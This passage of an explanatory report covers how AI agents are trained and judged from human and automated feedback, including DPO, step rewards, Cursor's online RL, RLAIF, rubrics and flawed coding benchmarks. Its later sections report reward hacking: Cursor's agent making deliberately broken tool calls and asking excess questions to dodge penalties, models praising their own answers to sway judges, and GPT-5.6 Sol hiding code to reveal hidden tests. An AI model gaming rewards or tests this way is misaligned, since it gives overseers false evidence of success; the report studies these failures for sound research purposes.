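It relies on a known result about the penalised training described above. The ideal model gives each output a probability proportional to *p*_start · e^(*r*/β). Solving this for the reward gives

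*r* = β · ln(*p*_ideal / *p*_start) + *c*

where *c* depends on the prompt but not on the output. Calculating *c* would require a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *c* cancels. The model's own probabilities can then take the place of the rewards. If a person chose A over B, the loss is

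−ln σ(β · ln[*p*_new(A) / *p*_start(A)] − β · ln[*p*_new(B) / *p*_start(B)])

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the model gives the person's choice a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes A twice as likely as before and B half as likely, the chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs the model ranks wrongly influence training more than pairs it already ranks correctly. Without this weighting, the model's outputs could degenerate.

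DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of these tests involved an agent with tools. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which won't cover new habits the agent picks up during training until someone collects more.

### One verdict and forty steps

A single rating of a whole trajectory, such as the engineer's four stars, doesn't show which steps led to it. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks grow longer.

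Suppose the agent attempts the same clean-up eight times, taking 40 steps each time. Six attempts succeed and get a reward of 1. The other two get 0 because the agent deletes the records of 300 real customers at step 23. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) explains that one common method, group relative policy optimisation, credits each attempt by comparing its outcome with those of the group. The average reward here is 0.75. In a simple version, each step of a successful attempt gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and each step of a failed attempt gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

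With step feedback, a reviewer could instead mark the deletion as −1 and leave the other steps at 0. For one of the failed attempts, the two kinds of feedback look like this:

| | Outcome feedback | Step feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | The final database | Each of the 40 steps |
| Signal for step 23, the deletion | −0.75 | −1 |
| Signal for each of the other 39 steps | −0.75 | 0 |

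When an attempt fails, outcome feedback discourages its 39 sound steps as strongly as the deletion. It can still work, because the sound steps also occur in successful attempts. Suppose each step gets 0.25 for each of the six successful attempts it appears in and −0.75 for each of the two failed ones. If the agent counts the rows in all eight attempts, that step gets a total of 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 0, while the deletion, which occurs only in the failed attempts, gets 2 × −0.75 = −1.5. But if the agent also listed the tables alphabetically in only the two failed attempts, this harmless habit would get −1.5 too. The agent needs more attempts to distinguish the habit from the mistake. If all eight attempts fail, every step gets 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

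Outcome feedback also rewards luck. An agent that deletes records without a backup and happens to choose the right table gets the same reward as one that worked carefully. This may be the more serious problem for trust, because the training would encourage a risky habit that goes unnoticed until the agent is unlucky.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared feedback on individual steps of a maths solution with feedback on the final answer alone. Human labellers marked steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, producing 800,000 labels. One reward model was trained on these labels, and another only on whether the final answer was right. Each model then chose the solution it rated best from 100 solutions to each question in a set taken from recent science and maths exams. The model trained on step labels chose a correct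 solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

The two reward models were trained on different data, so the type of feedback may not fully explain the difference in their results. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both types of feedback, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Step feedback again gave better results, but they cite earlier work by Uesato and colleagues that found little difference in final performance on grade school maths. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

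The reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. In the database example, a trajectory with 39 steps rated at 0.99 and one rated at 0.10 would score 0.07, while one with 40 steps rated at 0.99 would score 0.67. Multiplying the estimates exposes the bad step clearly, but it also penalises length. A trajectory of 400 steps, each rated at 0.99, would score only 0.02.

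### Where step feedback comes from

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is less clear-cut than that of a step in a mathematical proof, which is usually either valid or not, and developers have to estimate it from what happens later. For example, dropping a database table at step 23 is fine if the agent checked a backup at step 12, but reckless otherwise. A human reviewer therefore has to understand the earlier steps too, so labeling forty steps can take much more work than clicking forty times.

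According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. To use continuations, the developer restores the database to its state just before step 23 and lets the agent finish the task ten times. Perhaps eight succeed. The developer then does the same from just after step 23, and none succeed. The drop from 80% to zero identifies the deletion as the bad step, and people only have to define success. But this takes many extra runs, and it requires a copy of the environment that the developer can reset, because some real actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

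An option that needs fewer resources is to divide credit or blame for the final result unevenly among the earlier steps. *AttnSR* (2026) does this with the model's attention, the part of its computation that determines how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next one. A step gets a larger share when later steps attend to it more. The paper treats attention as a rough guide to relevance, not as evidence that a step caused the outcome. Its results suggest larger gains on long, complex tasks than on short ones.

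Developers can also combine step and outcome feedback. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, added the final reward to the average of several votes by another model on each step. An agent that solved maths problems with software tools scored 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.19 with outcomes alone. For an agent that operated a computer through its screen, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. The second gain is small, and the researchers tested that agent on tasks it had trained on. Both agents used small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

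More detailed feedback can make training worse if the details are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a reward model that favours plausible steps over valid ones can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In experiments, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that making credit for individual steps depend on final success helped, as it kept the agent from being rewarded for promising steps that didn't lead to success. Rewarding whole steps also worked better than rewarding individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

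Feedback can also include the right answer for a step. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its own coding model this way. If the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist but recovers, the mistake barely affects the final reward because hundreds of other tool calls went well. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the missing tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Cursor then trains the model, for that step only, to behave without the hint more like it does with the hint.

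### Learning from ordinary use

Hired reviewers are expensive, but people who use an agent react to its work all day. They accept, edit or undo its changes, interrupt it, or complain. Cursor has published unusually specific accounts of how it turns these reactions into rewards.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a simple case of learning from human feedback. Cursor Tab suggests the next edit while a developer types, and the developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. It isn't an agent, because it only completes code. It handled more than 400 million requests a day, which produced a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

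Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so it is better than showing nothing. At 10%, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The two options are equal at 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

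The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because people's reactions to an older version may be to suggestions that the new one would not make. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and received fewer unwanted ones.

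This kind of training requires a definition of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open reproduction, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a developer reads a suggestion for eleven seconds and then accepts it, the model would therefore be trained as if the suggestion were bad.

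*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for training Composer, the model behind Cursor's agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for unexpected declines in performance and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

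These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or margins of error. Whether an edit survives is probably a better signal than a click, since it depends on what the developer does after seeing the code in place. But a security flaw can survive for years because nobody notices it.

Cursor's agent, Composer, also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as bad examples.

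Another gap arose because part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. It asked more and more questions and edited less and less, until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. Because a flaw in the reward can produce questions that look like caution to a user, the number of questions an agent asks is weak evidence that it recognises its own limits.

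Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation, which developers call reward hacking, is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users want working code and will react if they don't get it. This is convincing for failures that users can see, but less so for the hidden flaw, which would affect neither the survival of edits nor the number of complaints. Cursor also found the excess of questions by monitoring the agent's editing rate, which suggests that developers can't rely on users' reactions alone.

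Users of Composer usually responded within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and work in the background for several hours between responses. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. Each response will also apply to more steps, which makes credit assignment harder.

### Learning from what users say

Some complaints include a correction. If the engineer writes "you should have checked the foreign keys first", the agent could learn from the correction as well as from her displeasure.

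Researchers have tried for some time to train models with written corrections. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person criticised a model's first answer, the model wrote several revisions, and a scoring function picked the revision that best incorporated the criticism. The researchers then trained the model on the selected revisions. This works only if the model can understand the criticism. In a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

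Wang and colleagues bring this closer to everyday use. After each of the agent's actions, another model reads the user's reply and rates the action as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a useful correction, that model also writes a short hint. Training then moves the agent's behaviour without the hint towards its behaviour with it, much as Cursor's does. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" produces a positive rating but no hint.

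An agent can also learn from a user's edits. Zou and colleagues describe PRELUDE, a system that infers lasting preferences from the changes people make to an agent's text. If the engineer always shortens the agent's reports before sending them to her boss, the system could infer that she likes short reports. That inference could be wrong, because she may shorten them only to suit her boss.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much current agents depend on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues reported how many prompts they used at each stage of training, but Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 gives no number for demonstrations, comparisons or user reactions. Cursor does say that it trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, including some with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a test suite computes the training signal.

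### Keeping corrections in memory

An agent can also change its behaviour without training. When the engineer says that the accounts department needs the records of inactive customers, the agent can save this as a note. At the start of the next clean-up, its software finds the note and adds it to the model's prompt. The weights stay the same, but the agent is now less likely to propose deleting those records. Ouyang and colleagues mention an early version of this from 2022, in which Madaan and colleagues improved GPT-3's performance by adding written human feedback to its prompts. An agent can save successes as well as corrections. Zou and colleagues describe AdaPlanner, which stores successful plans as skills for later tasks.

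Wang and colleagues compared their training method with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee. A language model played three users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-generated, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The user's opening message never stated the preference. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first reply satisfied the user three sessions in a row.

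| Simulated user | Training, one model for all three | Training, one model each | Mem0, separate users | Cognee, separate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

With a separate model for each user, training took about as long as memory on average, though it was faster for the teaching assistant and the teacher and slower for the student. When all three users shared a model, training was faster for each of them, while memory took about as long as before, at 14.5 and 14.9 sessions on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning one user's preference helped with the others. Sharing a model might not help users with conflicting preferences in this way.

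The preferences were also simple enough that a single note could express each one. The student objected to features such as bold text and numbered lists, and the teaching assistant wanted grading of at least 100 tokens. It is harder to write a note that teaches an agent to recognise a risky database command in a situation nobody has described, and training on many examples may work better. The experiment doesn't test this, and real users may be less consistent than simulated ones.

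Notes take up space in the model's prompt every time it uses them, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas training adds nothing to the prompt. A note also fails if the software doesn't find it or the model doesn't follow it. But the engineer can read a note, correct it, and delete it when the accounts department no longer needs the old records, which she can't do with a change to the weights. A mistake in a note affects the agents that read it, while a mistaken label in training can change how the agent behaves for every customer.

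## Can agents be trained without human judgement?

Human labels are expensive and often contradict each other, so developers want a training signal that doesn't depend on people. The strongest case that this is possible begins with work that a program can check. If a test suite shows whether code works, a contractor's opinion of the code may add little except noise. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning using only verifiable rewards, which a program computes. DeepSeek even skipped the usual first stage of imitating written answers, according to *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025).

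When no program can check an agent's work, another model can compare two outputs or score one against written criteria far more cheaply than people can. People may also become worse judges as agents improve. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes that people find it hard to evaluate the complex behaviour of systems that surpass them.

Developers can already train some agents without a person judging any individual attempt, but it is much harder to find an agent trained without any human judgement about what counts as success. In chess, the rules define winning, so a program can learn by playing against itself. But nothing in a customer database defines "clean", so the engineer's company has to decide what it means.

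### Feedback from a model

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to replace people's labels with a model's. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called the "constitution". A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model. This kind of training became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

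Besides writing the principles, people made the choices that taught the reward model about helpfulness. Only the harmlessness labels came from the AI model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic didn't directly compare human and AI labels.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared training on human labels with training on AI labels. They took existing pairs of answers that people had labelled, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same kind of pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of a much smaller model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Human evaluators, who didn't know what data each model was trained on, judged the results.

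| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the starting model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Rated harmless, harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's harmless rate was 64%. In direct comparisons with the model trained on human labels, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is a tie. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In one version of the dialogue experiment, the starting model supplied the rewards for its own training, and evaluators still preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time.

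This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for short texts. However, for each task the researchers chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with human preferences, so people's labels had already shaped the AI labels. The models are also old, and a summary is much easier to judge than a forty-step clean-up.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes feedback from a model as replacing the probability that a person prefers an output with the probability that the model does. The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities match and how the model's bias affects later training.

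If a language model's labels match people's on most pairs, people could label only the few where they don't. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for those few by having a language model label every pair and training a reward model on the labels. Suppose the language model preferred clean-up A to B, but the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, so it may be wrong. Xu and colleagues automatically reverse the labels that conflict most strongly, send less clear cases to people, and retrain the reward model on the corrected data.

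On two public datasets of dialogues and summaries, Xu and colleagues' method matched the quality of fully human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on fully human-labelled data. The researchers attribute this to careful selection of the data.

The weakness of this approach is that the reward model will learn mistakes the language model makes consistently. If the language model always prefers clean-ups with elegant summaries, the reward model will too, and because the two agree, those pairs won't reach a person. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the pairs on which the two models agree most, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data. That should reveal an obvious mistake but could easily miss a subtler one.

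### Judges that train agents

Researchers often check an automated judge against human labels and then train agents on the judge's verdicts. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) compared its judge with human verdicts on 296 trajectories of agents operating phones, and the judge agreed with them on 90% of the English tasks and 89% of the Chinese ones. In *ParaAgent* (2026), which used 100 trajectories, the judge matched human verdicts 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness.

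These checks matter for training as well as for measurement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent using rewards from different judges, and report that the judges that did better against human labels also produced better agents. This supports using good judges, but unlike Lee and colleagues' experiment, it does not include a comparison with a model trained on human labels.

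A judge can also pass its check and then fail in training. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated lander that was supposed to land on the left, which the handwritten reward didn't require. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. But the lander trained on the judge's choices crashed every time. Early in training, nearly all the comparisons were between two crashes, and nobody had tested whether the judge could tell a bad crash from a slightly better one.

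After the researchers rewrote the descriptions that the judge read, at least 97% of the landings were on the left, compared with 52% under the handwritten reward. The lander had therefore learned the missing requirement from the judge. But it landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% when it learned from comparisons based on the true objective.

The same problem could affect language-model agents. *ParaAgent* checked its judge on what it calls gold trajectories, but during training a judge has to score the agent's own attempts, including the clumsy early ones. A figure such as 89% therefore applies to the trajectories that people labelled, and may not hold for those the agent produces during training.

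### Rewards from a program

Verifiable rewards do not require a judge. For the database, a program could count the remaining duplicates and confirm that every real customer still has a record. Its result would be the same each time and would not depend on how fluently the agent summarised its work.

A program can check the steps too. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, created a language for rules about trajectories, such as "a citation must follow every search". Each rule has a weight, and the score is

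score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Suppose making a backup has a weight of 5, testing the query on ten rows a weight of 3, and reporting the number of deletions a weight of 2. An agent that skips only the test scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Because the score gives credit for partial success, the agent can learn even when no attempt is perfect.

Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 examples. Half of the reward came from this score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from how closely the trajectory matched a reference. On kinds of procedure excluded from training, the share of correct answers rose by 38 percentage points and compliance with the rules rose by 17.5. Neither a person nor a model judged any of the agent's attempts.

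The tasks were artificial, though. The tools performed simple arithmetic on whole numbers, so a program could generate the correct trajectory for every example. Elkoussy and Perez still had to design the procedures and decide how much each rule mattered. With equal weights, one early arithmetic mistake could ruin the score of an agent that had otherwise followed the procedure, so they gave roughly 73% of the weight to rules about the order and number of tool calls. Another designer might reasonably give more weight to the arithmetic. These choices affect every attempt the agent makes in training, much as a reviewer's preferences would.

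### Rubrics scored by a judge

Many tasks, such as explaining a database change to the accounts department, have no result that a program can check. For these tasks, developers can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have an automated judge decide whether the output meets each one. Rezaei and colleagues give each criterion a weight, which is negative for something the output should avoid. Their reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the output meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

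Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for explaining which records the agent merged, 3 for listing the deleted tables and 2 for saying how to restore them, and subtracts 4 for claiming a check that the agent never made. A report that meets the first two criteria but falsely claims a check scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4, where 10 is the maximum number of points.

Rezaei and colleagues started with human-written rubrics containing about 49,000 criteria for some 3,400 training prompts. Writing these took a lot of work, but a rubric can score any number of answers to its prompt, whereas a human comparison covers only two outputs.

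Rubrics can miss problems because people write them before they have seen what training will produce. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, in which models learned to praise their own answers. The models would add a line saying that their advice was the most relevant, and the judge often accepted this claim. The original criteria hadn't forbidden this, presumably because nobody had expected it.

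Rezaei and colleagues let another model add criteria to the rubric during training. It compares an answer from the model being trained with one from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. It suggests that models can do some of the revising of a rubric, though the researchers measured part of the improvement against criteria that people had written.

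Models can also write entire rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that model-written rubrics worked better when the model had a reference answer, and takes this as evidence that expert input matters. Those rubrics came from 2025 models, and a reference answer may help newer models less. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a newer model on model-written rubrics but still used experts' rubrics to evaluate the trained model.

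Using expert judgement as the standard for evaluation doesn't prove that training needs it. A model could, in principle, learn well from machine-written criteria that nobody has checked, but the developer would then have no independent way to find out whether it had.

### When tests reject correct work

A test result may not settle whether an agent has succeeded, although verifiable rewards are often described as if it does. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, is a useful example because several groups have checked its tests. For each problem, the agent gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. Developers have mostly used the set to measure agents, but training with test suites relies on the same kind of check.

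OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem's description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

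The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to solve, so flawed problems were more likely to be audited. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had confidently estimated that 5–10% of the problems in the whole set were flawed. The 82 flawed problems OpenAI found already make up more than 10% of the set, so Epoch's estimate was probably too low, unless the two organisations counted different things as flaws.

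The tests for the remaining 362 problems may instead accept incorrect solutions. Since o3 solved these problems reliably, their tests evidently accept some solutions, but auditing the problems a model fails is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient.

Some successes were suspicious too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its reasoning included details from the software's published release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so a model might pass a task more by remembering the fix than by working it out.

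OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

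The agents found most of the problems, which suggests that models can do much of the auditing. The largest difference between people and agents was in tests that check too little. People chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. An agent trained on such tests would be rewarded for incomplete work.

The leading pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed what they checked for. It may also have copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some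 models did this. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

### When tests accept work that people would reject

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested for the opposite error by asking whether open-source maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

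The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so their standards varied. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

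Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which matter less to someone who only wants the program to run. Others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the original fault. A reward based on the tests would have been given for all the rejected changes.

METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long list of overly strict tests, but 27 problems from three projects are too few to show how common such tests are.

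The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human contributor normally could, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better, especially if their training has rewarded tidy code. Still, the result shows that code could pass the tests without satisfying the people responsible for it.

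### Deciding what counts as cheating

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

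| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

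The same recorded attempts give results that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on a decision that can't be made by running the tests. METR can forbid reading the hidden answer, but somebody had to write that rule, and the wording of a task may affect how often a model cheats. The decision also matters in training. If the program counts an undetected exploit as a success, the agent learns to use it again, just as Cursor's agent learned to make broken tool calls because they carried no penalty.

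### The work left for people

Automation has replaced people most completely in judging individual outputs. Programs can judge results that are easy to check, and models can judge summaries and ordinary dialogue about as well as the people whose labels Lee and colleagues used. The evidence is weaker for long agent tasks, because most of it compares an automated judge's verdicts with people's rather than comparing the agents that would result from training on each.

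Much of the human work now comes before training. For the reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labeled and verified a core set of comparisons under a strict protocol. Models then used that set to select far more training data without further human supervision. *DigiData* (2025) trained an automated judge of phone agents on 9,091 trajectories with human verdicts, and the judge could then score new trajectories by itself. In such a system, people's verdicts still influence the agent through the judge.

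Even when models draft the material, people often correct it. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), models wrote computer tasks and divided them into subgoals, and people then removed unclear or unsafe tasks and corrected the subgoals. Labelling the agents' steps took more than 5,000 person-hours. Accuracy matters more than volume in a benchmark, though, and a developer generating millions of training tasks would probably check only a sample.

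People's remaining work during and after training is mostly finding out where the automated signal is wrong. People labelled the comparisons that were difficult for the models in RLTHF, noticed that the lander's judge couldn't rank crashes, and found weak tests that OpenAI's agents had missed. Models already do part of this work and will probably do more. Deciding what the agent is for is harder to hand over, because it depends on what people want from the work. A program could reward every future clean-up of the engineer's database, but the agent would delete the inactive customers' records each time unless somebody told it that the accounts department still needs them.

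## How well do people judge what agents do?

Even after the engineer tells the agent to keep the inactive customers' records, somebody has to notice if it deletes them anyway. The catch rate best measures how well people notice such errors, but it requires reference labels, which are expensive. Researchers who collect human feedback more often report agreement, because they can calculate it from the labels they already have.

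### How often people agree

The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so Cohen's kappa is about (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

The 73% agreement rate also gives a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each contractor finds it with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73, which gives a *p* of about 0.84. About one label in six would then be wrong. Contractors who tend to make the same mistakes could agree this often and be less accurate. But some pairs may have no right answer, in which case disagreement isn't an error.

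Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues note that the researchers on an earlier text-summarising project (Stiennon et al., 2020) agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of contractors without the screening test that the first group had passed, and this second group agreed with each other slightly more often than the first, at 77%. The test selected people who were good at spotting harmful outputs and sensitive to different groups' preferences, and such people won't necessarily agree more.

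Agreement between people varies greatly with the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. However, the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, so the bad ones were probably easy to spot.

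At the other extreme, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of scientific papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human experts who reviewed the same paper overlapped on only 3.4% of their criticisms. They may have noticed different problems rather than disagreed, since one might criticise the statistics and the other a missing control group. But if reviews of agents' work are similar, we can't be confident that a reviewer who finds two faults in a trajectory has found them all.

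There are few figures on how well experts judge long agent trajectories. The closest evidence may be METR's study of code, in which maintainers disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions on human-written changes about a third of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect changes in the projects' standards.

### Mistaking style for accuracy

People often treat confident or fluent writing as a sign that the content is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive, and other work that found the same for long or flattering answers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Judging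 by confidence and fluency may work reasonably well with human experts, but a language model can write fluently when it is wrong.

Thorough reasoning can also be a poor guide to whether a model's answer is correct. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students rated GPT-5.4's analysis of 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using the court's own reasoning for comparison. They rated the model's steps 4.45 out of 5 for comprehensiveness when the prompt described the steps the court follows, and 3.95 when the prompt was basic. Yet the model correctly predicted the court's decision 77% of the time with the detailed prompt and 82% with the basic one.

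That gap is a single case, so the detailed prompt probably didn't make the predictions worse. The students rated the reasoning, as they were asked to, so their ratings don't measure how often the model reaches the right decision.

### Judging in a hurry

Wen and colleagues measured how often people miss errors when they have little time. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem and could run it on their own tests.

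The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The 10 for the programming task were university students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct verdicts.

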